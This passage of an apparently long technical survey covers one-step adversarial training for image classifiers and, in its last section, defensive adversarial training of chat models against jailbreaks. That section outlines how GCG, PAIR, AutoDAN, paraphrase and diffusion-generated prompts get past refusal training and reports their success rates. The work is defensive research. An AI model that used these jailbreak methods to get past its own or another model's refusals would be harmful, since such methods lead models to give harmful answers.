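Mehouachi and Jabari argue that FGSM becomes dangerous when a few coordinates hold most of the gradient. FGSM moves all coordinates by the same amount, so most of its perturbation then goes into coordinates that hardly affect the loss.

They measure concentration with a version of the participation ratio, which physicists use to estimate how many sites an electron is spread over:

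PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

For a gradient with d coordinates, PR₁ is d if all entries have the same magnitude and 1 if only one is nonzero. For g = (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1), it is 4.6² / 10.26, or about 2.06. By this measure, the gradient is concentrated in about two of its four coordinates.

The ratio also gives the angle θ between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps:

cos θ = √(PR₁ / d)

Here the cosine is √(2.06 / 4), or about 0.72, so the angle is 44 degrees. Mehouachi and Jabari proved that lowering p never increases the angle between the ℓp step and the gradient.

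In a wide CIFAR-10 network, PR₁ fell sharply when the collapse began. The drop doesn't show that gradient concentration causes the collapse, because a distorted loss surface could itself concentrate the gradients. Mehouachi and Jabari call part of this analysis preliminary.

They also suggest why noise helps. Adding random noise to a gradient is likely to raise PR₁ if the noise is larger than enough of the gradient's small entries, but noise smaller than every entry lowers PR₁ on average. The proof covers only noise added directly to the gradient, whereas N-FGSM adds noise to the image, which may change the gradient in a very different way.

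### Choosing p for each image

The adaptive version of the method chooses a separate p for every image in the batch:

1. Compute the input gradient and the angle θ between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps.
2. Set a slightly smaller target angle, (1 − β)θ. The recommended β is between 0.01 and 0.1.
3. Find the q whose step has approximately the target angle, and convert it to p.
4. Take the ℓp step and update the weights on the result.

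Step 3 uses an approximation for q close to 1:

q = 1 + ( cos((1 − β)θ) / cos θ − 1 ) / ΔH

ΔH, the entropy gap, measures how unequal the gradient entries are. With ρᵢ = |gᵢ| / ‖g‖₁,

ΔH = Σ ρᵢ ln ρᵢ − (1/d) Σ ln ρᵢ

It is zero if all the entries have the same magnitude and about 1.07 in the example. With β = 0.1, the target angle is just under 40 degrees and p is about 16. With β = 0.01, p is about 144, and the step is very close to FGSM. The method needs no extra pass through the network, and in one test, training with it took only 2% longer than training with FGSM.

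On ImageNet, Mehouachi and Jabari fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 15 epochs. They took the results for the other methods from de Jorge and colleagues. The test was fifty-step PGD:

| Training | Clean, 4/255 | PGD, 4/255 | Clean, 6/255 | PGD, 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 48.50% | 25.86% | 48.55% | 0.08% |
| Random-start FGSM | 50.81% | 25.12% | 47.67% | 16.49% |
| N-FGSM | 47.56% | 26.28% | 47.70% | 17.12% |
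| Adaptive ℓp | 48.42% | 28.35% | 48.61% | 19.79% |

The adaptive step avoided the collapse at 6/255 and was 2.7 points more robust than N-FGSM. The networks come from two studies, so a difference this small could be due to the training set-up.

On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the adaptive method led N-FGSM by 12 points under PGD (37.2% to 25.1%) but by only three under AutoAttack (25.9% to 22.5%). Clean accuracy in the AutoAttack runs was 58.4% for the adaptive method and 52.9% for N-FGSM.

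The adaptive method did not collapse in 200-epoch runs with a wide network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But in a separate test, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with β = 0.04 collapsed late in training. Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a larger β in that case, so β still needs tuning.

### Shape or length

A lower p makes the perturbation shorter as well as changing its shape. At a given ε, an ℓp perturbation is longest in the ℓ2 norm when all its entries have the same magnitude, and its length is then

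ε d^(1/2 − 1/p)

On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 coordinates and ε = 8/255, the limits are:

| p | Change to each value, in brightness levels | Greatest ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 8 | 1.74 |
| 32 | 6.2 | 1.35 |
| 16 | 4.8 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The fixed-p experiments therefore varied shape and length together. At p = 2, an attack that changes all the values equally can move each by only a seventh of a brightness level, which would explain why training was stable and gave little robustness to changes of eight levels.

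Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that shortening the FGSM step to 7/255 can be enough to prevent the collapse. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* reports that choosing the step size separately for each image also prevents it.

But length is not the whole cause, since N-FGSM and PGD training on the cube's corners can both avoid the collapse with perturbations at least as long as FGSM's. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports a more direct test. Each perturbation was random noise plus a gradient step of size α, stretched to the ℓ2 length of a plain FGSM perturbation. At ε = 12/255, training avoided the collapse with α = 0.25ε and α = 0.5ε but collapsed with α = 0.75ε. All three perturbations had the same length, so the difference must have come from their direction. Perturbations closer to the starting noise were safer but produced less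 robust networks. At 8/255, where none of the three collapsed, α = 0.75ε gave 43.8% robust accuracy, almost ten points more than α = 0.25ε.

This control varied the balance between noise and gradient, not p. The matching test for the ℓp method would scale each perturbation to FGSM's length, but Mehouachi and Jabari compared values of p at the same ε. They did replace only the step in a CIFAR-10 recipe that used a noisy start and a penalty for changes in the network's outputs under attack. One of three runs collapsed with the FGSM step and none did with the adaptive step, which also gave clean accuracy about three points higher than in the two surviving FGSM runs. However, the adaptive step also shortened the perturbation, and one collapse in three runs is weak evidence.

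A rough calculation suggests that shorter perturbations do not fully explain the adaptive method's success. If the magnitudes of the gradient entries follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, the cosine between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps is 0.71 and ΔH is 1. With β = 0.01, the formula then gives a p of about 129, which shortens a CIFAR-10 perturbation by only about 6%. At ε = 16/255, this is like reducing an FGSM step to 15/255, still far above the 6/255 at which plain FGSM training works. Yet the wide network did not collapse at 16/255 with this β. If real gradients are much more concentrated than the exponential distribution implies, the formula would give a lower p and shorten the perturbation more.

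### One-step training against ℓ1 attacks

In ℓ1, the usual step changes too few values, whereas FGSM may change too many. With a budget of 12, the ℓ1 step may change as few as 12 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, found that ℓ1 training is more likely to collapse than ℓ2 or ℓ∞ training. They attribute this to attack steps that change only the K coordinates with the largest gradients. The network learns to resist changes to a few values but remains vulnerable when an attack spreads the same total change over more of them.

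Even ten attack steps may not prevent this if every step has the same bias. In *Mind the box* (2021), Croce and Hein trained with ten steps of the ℓ1 attack from Tramèr and Boneh, changing the top 1% of the values at each step. The network stayed robust to that attack but failed completely against a stronger one. Changing the top 5% prevented the collapse, but final robust accuracy was only around 50%. Training with ten steps of their own ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD reached 59.7%.

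Jiang and colleagues' one-step method, Fast-EG-ℓ1, moves along the whole gradient and then projects the result into an ℓ1 ball:

δ = Π( δ₀ + α g / ‖g‖₂ )

Here δ₀ is the starting perturbation, α is √ε, and the ball has a radius of 2ε, twice the radius used in testing. The projection Π subtracts the same amount from the magnitude of every entry and sets an entry to zero if its magnitude would become negative.

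For g = (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1), a starting point of zero and ε = 1, the gradient step is (0.94, −0.31, 0.16, 0.03). Its ℓ1 length is 1.44, so it fits inside the training ball of radius 2 and needs no projection. Projecting it into a ball of radius 1 would give (0.80, −0.18, 0.02, 0), and the usual one-coordinate step would give (1, 0, 0, 0). Training with the larger ball therefore preserves more of the small changes.

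Jiang and colleagues compared their method with multi-step Auto-PGD training and with other one-step methods. The accuracies below were measured under AutoAttack. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. A dash means they reported no result.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ε = 12 | Hours, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, ε = 6 | ImageNet-100, ε = 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 55.77% | 2.58 | 42.18% | – |
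| Random-start FGSM | 36.29% | 0.76 | 33.23% | 36.64% |
| GradAlign | 36.38% | 1.52 | 33.19% | – |
| N-FGSM | 44.21% | 0.65 | 35.79% | 30.28% |
| NuAT | 48.35% | 1.01 | 36.46% | 45.82% |
| Fast-EG-ℓ1 | 50.27% | 0.67 | 38.03% | 46.74% |

Fast-EG-ℓ1 was the most robust one-step method on all three datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it was 5.5 points behind Auto-PGD training, which took almost four times as long. Reducing the training radius from 2ε to ε lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.3% to 38.2% and clean accuracy from 76.1% to 69.7%. This fits the sparsity explanation, because the smaller ball removes more of the small changes.

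The adaptive ℓp method and Fast-EG-ℓ1 both move the attack closer to the direction of the gradient, the first from a very dense step and the second from a very sparse one. That may be why both are more stable, but neither study separates the effect of direction from that of length.

### One-step training against ℓ0 attacks

An ℓ0 limit restricts only how many pixels the attacker may change, so each chosen pixel can take any valid value. (The count is not a true norm, because doubling a perturbation does not double the count.) These attacks are even sparser than ℓ1 attacks. Scionis and colleagues point out that public benchmarks do not test robustness to sparse perturbations.

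Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* that one-step ℓ0 training on CIFAR-10 produced 0.0% robust accuracy, compared with 36.2% for twenty-step training. They traced the collapse to the locations of the changed pixels rather than the size of the changes.

The gradient is a poor guide to which pixels an ℓ0 attack should change, because it predicts the effect of a tiny change to each pixel, while the attack may turn a black pixel white. The effect of changing one pixel also depends on which others are changed, and there are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten pixels from a 32 by 32 image. A one-step attack has to rely on its first ranking of the pixels, without the later steps that let a multi-step attack replace bad choices.

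This also makes remedies developed for other norms less useful. For instance, a variable step length can correct an ℓ∞ perturbation that goes too far in a useful direction, but it cannot move an ℓ0 perturbation to different pixels. The later version of the study, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against ℓ0 Bounded Perturbations*, reports that existing fast methods for other norms do not properly solve the problem.

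Zhong and colleagues also found that the loss surface is rougher in ℓ0 training than in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ training, which makes a single gradient even less reliable. Their remedy, Fast-LS-ℓ0, smooths the surface by using soft labels, as in label smoothing, and a training objective like that of TRADES. It raised the robust accuracy of one-step training to 63.0%. Twenty-step training reached 36.2%, but without the smoother loss, so the comparison does not show that one step is better than twenty.

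## 2022 to 2026: one-step and multi-step training under equal conditions

Many comparisons of one-step and multi-step training vary more than the attack, so a better loss, a longer schedule or a larger network may explain the result. When researchers hold everything else fixed, the best one-step methods come close to multi-step training at the usual CIFAR-10 radius but fall behind at larger ones.

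### The gap grows with the radius

In 2022, de Jorge and colleagues trained the same 18-layer network with N-FGSM and with PGD-10 on the same schedule. The networks had similar clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but PGD-10 training gave higher robust accuracy, and the gap grew with ε. They suggest this is partly because the number of possible perturbations grows very quickly with ε, and ten steps search them more thoroughly than one. Two-step PGD training collapsed at larger values of ε where N-FGSM did not.

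Andriushchenko and Flammarion's earlier results for a similar network trained with PGD-10 allow a rough estimate of the gap. Training with N-FGSM gave about two points less robustness at 8/255 and more than five points less at 16/255.

De Jorge and colleagues also tried to make one-step methods more robust at 8/255 by training them at a larger radius. Random-start FGSM collapsed at 12/255. GradAlign, which penalises changes in the input gradient, improved its robust accuracy from 48.1% to 50.6%, about the level of PGD-10 training, but its clean accuracy fell from 81.9% to 73.3%.

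### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao built the FastAT Benchmark, published in April 2026, because results from different papers had become so hard to compare. They reimplemented over twenty methods in one codebase and trained them all at ε = 8/255 under the same rules:

- Every method uses the same network, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet.
- Training lasts 100 epochs, with the same learning-rate schedule and the same random crops and mirroring.
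- No method may use extra or synthetic images.
- Each result is the average of three runs with different random seeds.

These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 |
| GAT | 85.10% | 49.15% | 2,876 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 |

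LIET, which tries to remove clues to the label from the perturbation, beats plain PGD training by 5.7 points in just over a third of the time. GAT, which penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images, beats plain PGD training by 4.8 points with almost the same clean accuracy. On these figures, one-step training looks clearly better.

However, the one-step methods used weight averaging and plain PGD apparently did not. Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging to every method, but they also list PGD with averaging as a separate method. Memory use also suggests that plain PGD lacked averaging. FGSM and PGD with averaging both needed 1.39 gigabytes, while plain PGD needed 1.30, as expected if it kept no second copy of the weights.

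PGD with weight averaging is therefore the fair baseline. If averaging is the only difference between the two PGD rows, it raises robust accuracy by 6.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by three, with 1% more training time. LIET's robust accuracy is half a point below that of PGD with averaging, but almost six points above that of PGD without it. The corresponding gains from averaging were 5.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan and Yao did not run the one-step methods without averaging, so it is unclear how much averaging contributes to those methods' robustness.

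LIET still needs only 37% of the reference's training time. FGSM-RS-CS, a version of random-start FGSM designed to make training converge more smoothly, is even faster. It reached 48.64% accuracy under AutoAttack in 1,824 seconds, about a quarter of the reference's time. Small differences in time mean little, though, since plain FGSM took longer than FGSM-RS-CS despite doing the least work per update.

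### Why plain FGSM does not score zero

Plain FGSM training collapses under these rules. In one of the runs Pan repeated, accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Yet the benchmark lists FGSM training at 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Weight averaging and the choice of the final network explain the difference. The running average of the weights stays robust for longer than the current weights, and the program keeps whichever network had the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. For FGSM, this is an averaged network from early in the run, before the average also loses its robustness.

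The scores therefore describe the best network saved from each run, so a method can score fairly well even if all its runs collapse. The spread between seeds may not reveal the collapse either. FGSM's AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, compared with 5.3 for random-start FGSM, probably because FGSM collapses at nearly the same time in every run.

Choosing the network by its PGD-10 accuracy can also select one that withstands PGD-10 but isn't robust. ELLE, a method that penalises curvature in the loss, averaged 50.7% accuracy under PGD-10 but only 32.5% under AutoAttack, so at least one of its runs must have produced such a network.

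The test attack affects the ranking of healthy networks too. Under fifty-step PGD, LIET beat PGD training with averaging by 56.0% to 54.2%, reversing their order under AutoAttack. All the one-step methods in the CIFAR-10 table lost 4.7 to 6.0 points when the test changed from fifty-step PGD to AutoAttack, while PGD training with averaging lost 3.7. The variable-step method of Kim and colleagues lost 13 points, falling from 51.5% to 38.3%. A comparison based on PGD attacks alone would favour one-step training.

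### Harder datasets

CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and Tiny-ImageNet has larger and more varied images. The ranking of the methods changes considerably on both. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. Its last row is Pan's method from November 2026, which resets the weights to their running average when robustness drops.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
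|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| Free | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GAT | 49.15% | 22.06% | 11.33% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| Weight reset | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

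NuAT, which penalises the nuclear norm of the changes in a batch's outputs, was the most robust one-step method on CIFAR-10 in the original benchmark, but it did worse than plain FGSM on the other two datasets. GAT also did worse than FGSM on Tiny-ImageNet.

GAT and NuAT failed in different ways. GAT kept high clean accuracy, with 65.5% on CIFAR-100 and 57.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 57.6% and 48.1% for PGD with averaging, but its penalty was probably too weak on these datasets to make the network very robust. NuAT lost clean accuracy as well as robustness, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 14 points across seeds.

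Poor tuning may explain much of NuAT's decline, because Pan's method, which includes the same nuclear norm, also did badly on the harder datasets until Pan reduced the norm's weight. A benchmark with fixed settings partly measures how well those settings carry over to a new dataset, which matters to anyone who lacks the resources to retune them.

LIET and FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from a stored perturbation, stayed close to the multi-step reference on all three datasets. LIET beat the reference by 0.11 points on Tiny-ImageNet, but this is within the variation between seeds, and its clean accuracy was three points lower. N-FGSM was one point behind the reference on Tiny-ImageNet, but it took only 29% of the training time and needed no stored perturbations.

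### The weight-reset scores

Pan's method matches the multi-step reference on CIFAR-10 and beats it by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.70 on Tiny-ImageNet. It takes a little over half as long as the reference on CIFAR-10, so it saves less time than LIET. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet runs involved no resets, so those scores come from the underlying loss alone.

The small lead on CIFAR-100 may be partly due to tuning. Pan compared AutoAttack scores for more than a dozen settings on that dataset. Raising the nuclear norm weight from 1.0 to 1.25 increased the average from 26.57% to 27.15%, a bigger change than the lead. For the multi-step reference, Pan used the published benchmark results without new tuning. The lead on Tiny-ImageNet is larger than the variation between seeds, but each method was run only three times.

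Pan also checked whether different training methods make networks robust on different images, comparing which of 500 held-out images each of 16 healthy networks classified correctly under AutoAttack. Agreement, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for perfect agreement, around 0 for unrelated results), averaged 0.82 between pairs of healthy networks but only 0.39 for a collapsed one. The successful methods seem to protect largely the same images, though much of the agreement reflects how hard each image is to classify even without an attack, which alone gave a τ of 0.79.

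All these scores come from small networks at one radius in one norm, so they do not contradict the earlier finding that PGD-10 training gains an advantage as ε grows. Pan also helped create the benchmark, several of its leading methods and its additional test attack, CR. But AutoAttack comes from an independent group, and the benchmark's code is public, so others can check the results more easily.

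### Larger networks on ImageNet

One-step training can also serve as a first phase that takes little compute. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used two phases to train vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. The first phase made up most of the training and used shrunken images and a weak attack. The short second phase used full-size images and a stronger attack.

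They varied the number of attack steps in each phase on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, and tested the networks with twenty-step PGD:

| Steps in long phase | Steps in short phase | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 3 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 71.8% | 52.5% |

Using three steps in the long phase doubled the computation for that phase, lowered clean accuracy and added no robustness. In the short phase, three steps raised robust accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by two points. A brief period of multi-step training therefore gave the full benefit of the stronger attack, at least at a radius where plain FGSM training on ImageNet had already proved stable in 2020.

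For their largest network, with a billion weights, Wang and colleagues used two steps in the long phase and three afterwards. They trained it on more than a billion captioned images from the web. It reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack, up from the previous best ImageNet network's 59.6% under AutoAttack. Scale also improved transfer between norms. Although the network was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, it had 70.4% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks of radius 2 and 46.7% against ℓ1 attacks of radius 75. The previous best figures for networks trained only on ℓ∞ attacks were 56.2% and 33.8%.

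### What the RobustBench leaders use

The leading CIFAR networks were trained with multi-step attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the top CIFAR-10 network, which has 73.71% robust accuracy. They used ten PGD steps of 2/255, the TRADES loss with β = 5, and weight averaging. The second-place network is the same network with an operation added after training, and the third-place network comes from the same paper.

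Bartoldson and colleagues call ten-step attacks common practice on CIFAR-10, and the papers they cite include those that introduced the fourth and fifth entries. One of these papers, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), also introduced the leading CIFAR-100 model, which RobustBench lists at 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

RobustBench marks three CIFAR-10 entries as focused on fast training, and they rank 78th, 80th and 82nd. Free training, which lacks this mark, ranks 83rd. All four have robust accuracies between 41% and 45%. The attack cannot explain most of their 30-point gap to the leader, because the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues ranks 79th, with 44.04%. The leaders also have much larger networks and tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic training images. The four fast entries used no extra images, and all date from 2019 or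 2020. Bunzel found no robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard from after 2024, so the leaderboard is little help in judging the newest one-step methods.

Entries with 18-layer networks match the FastAT Benchmark better. The best one without extra images has 52.48% robust accuracy, two percentage points above PGD with averaging in the benchmark. Another, trained with 100 million synthetic images, has 58.50%. At this network size, extra data seems to matter more than the remaining difference between one-step and multi-step training. Pan and Yao caution that very large synthetic datasets may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate such scores.

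Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training update with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A one-step attack would leave much more computation for a larger network or more images, but the standings do not show whether that would make up for the weaker attack.

More computation alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas for how robustness grows with network size and the number and quality of training images, and the formulas predict a ceiling of about 90% on CIFAR-10. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the leading network. They scored no higher because some changes within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 had made images no longer look like their original class, so the original label was wrong.

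## 2024 to 2026: perturbing the embeddings and activations of language models

FGSM and PGD rely on small changes to the input, which are possible in images because a pixel's brightness can change slightly. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and replacing one token with another is always too large a change for these methods. Gradient attacks can instead change the embeddings, which are the learned lists of numbers that the model's first layer produces from tokens, or the activations that later layers compute from them. These numbers can change by any amount, but the result usually doesn't match any possible text, so most attackers couldn't produce it because they can only enter text.

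### One-step training on word embeddings

*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) applied the one-step ℓ2 perturbation, ε g/‖g‖₂, to the word embeddings of a text classifier. It rescaled the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance, because the network could otherwise have made the perturbation harmless by learning very large embeddings, much as hidden values had grown in the 2014 image experiments.

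One version of the method needs no labels. It looks for the perturbation that most changes the predicted probabilities, as TRADES later did, and it cut the error rate on film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random noise helped less. Miyato and colleagues proposed the method to improve ordinary accuracy, not as a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word. Later attempts to defend text classifiers this way had limited success. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), researchers attributed this to perturbations that do not resemble real text attacks.

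### Continuous attacks on chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Two common test attacks are GCG, which uses gradients to search for tokens to append to a request, and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request.

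R2D2, a 2024 method by Mazeika and colleagues, trains on GCG prompts. Each one takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes through the model. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced this search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings, which take ten passes of each kind. Their method, CAT, starts from a harmful request x, a safe answer y and a harmful answer ŷ:

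1. Change the embeddings of x in ten signed gradient steps that make ŷ more likely, keeping each token's change within an ℓ2 ball of radius ε.
2. Update the weights to make y more likely and ŷ less likely on the perturbed request.
3. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model stays useful.

Leaving out the weights of the terms, the loss is

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(yᵤ | xᵤ)

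where xᵤ and yᵤ are an ordinary request and its answer. The radius is a fraction of the average embedding length, 0.05 for the model Mistral-7B. Every token has its own ball, so the whole perturbation of an n-token request can have length ε√n.

The second term can fall without limit, and in early experiments it tended to take over until models refused ordinary requests too. CAT therefore nearly switches off the first two terms once they pass a threshold. A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It minimises

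(h − 1/(2β))²

where h measures how much more the trained model favours y over ŷ on the perturbed request than the original model did on the unperturbed one, in logarithms. With β = 0.25 the target for h is 2. Training therefore aims to multiply the odds of the safe answer by e², or about 7.4, and no further.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, and AutoDAN is another automated jailbreak method.

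| Model and training | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 54.3% | 100% | 87.5% | 65.0% | 90.0% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 50.7% | 100% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 69.4% | 97.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 67.3% | 65.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 67.2% | 90.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

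Robustness to embedding changes that no text can produce therefore carried over to GCG, though CAT gave little protection against PAIR on these two models. The perturbations were essential, since on the small model Gemma-2B, CAPO lowered GCG's success rate by 52.5 percentage points, while the same training without an attack lowered it by 2.5. Embedding attacks with no size limit still succeeded against every model, which is evidence that the robustness did not come from gradient masking.

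A whole CAPO run took 299 times fewer passes than an R2D2 run, and a CAT run took about 700 times fewer, partly because both used smaller batches and fewer updates. For a single adversarial example, the reduction is about 130-fold.

### One step instead of ten

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B using CAPO with one full-sized step. GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 points, slightly more than with ten steps, and the MMLU score fell by 2.5 points instead of 1.4. There was no sign of catastrophic overfitting, and there seem to be no published reports of it in language models.

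This is weak evidence that one-step training is safe here. The run had only about 360 weight updates, while the image network that Vivek and Babu studied showed the first signs of trouble after about 8,000. The only test attack was GCG, though a multi-step attack in embedding space would have been the most direct check.

*Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that one-step and multi-step embedding perturbations had the same direction in over 90% of dimensions in a film-review classification test, so extra steps added little. However, the classifiers tested had ordinary or multi-step training, and in image networks the two attacks also agree well until one-step training makes them diverge.

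### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper into the model, to its hidden activations. In a 2024 version by Casper and colleagues, the attack makes the desired answer less likely without aiming at any particular bad one. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead aimed the attack at a specific harmful answer. They used PGD with a separate ℓ2 limit at each of four layers (8, 16, 24 and 30), chose the size of the limit by trying several values, and changed only the activations at the positions of the request. The loss again raises the probability of the safe answer and lowers that of the harmful one.

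To defend against jailbreaks, they combined the hidden-layer perturbations with embedding perturbations. On Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded 19.7% of the time against the original model, 3.9% after refusal training without perturbations and 0.9% after the combined method. For PAIR, the figures were 8.9%, 14.3% and 3.3%. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Training took nine times as many passes as refusal training alone, compared with 6,558 times for R2D2. Because the combined method perturbs both the embeddings and the hidden layers, these Llama-3 results do not show how much the hidden-layer perturbations contribute.

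Latent training also changes how a model represents refusal. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that in a Llama-2 model trained this way, two directions in activation space accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless prompts, a larger share than in the original model.

### Adding text attacks

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of attack. In half of the batches, it rewrites harmful requests as persuasive paraphrases, then perturbs the paraphrases' embeddings within an ℓ2 ball. In the rest, it perturbs the embeddings of the original requests. DualAT, a simpler method, alternates between paraphrases and embedding perturbations without combining them.

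They counted a request as broken if any one of their attacks succeeded, which is the counterpart of union accuracy for images. The test again used 40 requests. XSTest has 250 harmless requests, many of which sound harmful. The amounts of compute are estimates for Zephyr-7B, and a dash means there is no figure.

| Training | Zephyr-7B, any attack succeeds | Zephyr-7B, XSTest answered | Llama-3-8B, any attack succeeds | Llama-3-8B, XSTest answered | Cost |
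|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 98.8% | 90.0% | 98.0% | – |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% | – | – | $192 |
| CAT | 67.5% | 50.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% | $20 |
| Latent | 97.5% | 93.2% | 67.5% | 84.4% | $8 |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5% | 94.0% | 70.0% | 84.4% | $9 |
| DualAT | 22.5% | 47.2% | 37.5% | 32.8% | – |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with GCG | 7.5% | 56.4% | 15.0% | 47.6% | $80 |

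Each method that trained on a single attack left the model vulnerable to another. On Zephyr-7B, R2D2 stopped every GCG attack but let 65% of paraphrases through. Training on paraphrases stopped nearly all of them, but GCG still succeeded 55% of the time. MixAT did better than DualAT on both models, though only by three requests on Zephyr-7B and five on Llama-3-8B. The latent rows come from models that Dékány and colleagues trained themselves. The Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri's team released did much better, at 40.0%, but Dékány's team could not reproduce that result with the public code.

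The attacks also need to be updated as the model changes during training. Computing them all in advance on the original Llama-3-8B raised the share of requests on which an attack succeeded from 25.0% to 52.5%.

According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a 2025 study by Fu and colleagues found that training on short GCG suffixes protects against much longer ones. Adversarial training with GCG may therefore not need long suffixes.

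### How far the protection carries over

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer the first theory of why embedding perturbations help against text at all. They study simplified transformers that solve linear regression problems from N examples in the prompt. The attacker may change the last M examples by up to ρ each. Apart from constants, their upper bound on the error is

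(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix. A larger training radius ε lowers the bound, even though the test attack changes the inputs and not the embeddings. The argument is suggestive at best for chat models. It concerns an upper bound, and the singular values themselves come out of training, so they may change with ε too.

Real models show a clear limit to this protection. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested them with fluent prompts from a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to fit a given answer. These are the success rates on Llama-3-8B for 100 harmful requests:

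| Training | GCG | Generated prompts | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent | 9% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

A larger radius ε is unlikely to solve this, because Hu and colleagues had already removed the limit on ε and restricted the attack only by its number of steps. A rewritten request differs in wording, order and length, and gradient steps from the original request evidently do not produce similar changes. Their method, DAT, runs CAT on 1,600 generated prompts. Both parts are necessary, since training on those prompts without embedding perturbations left the model open to other attacks.

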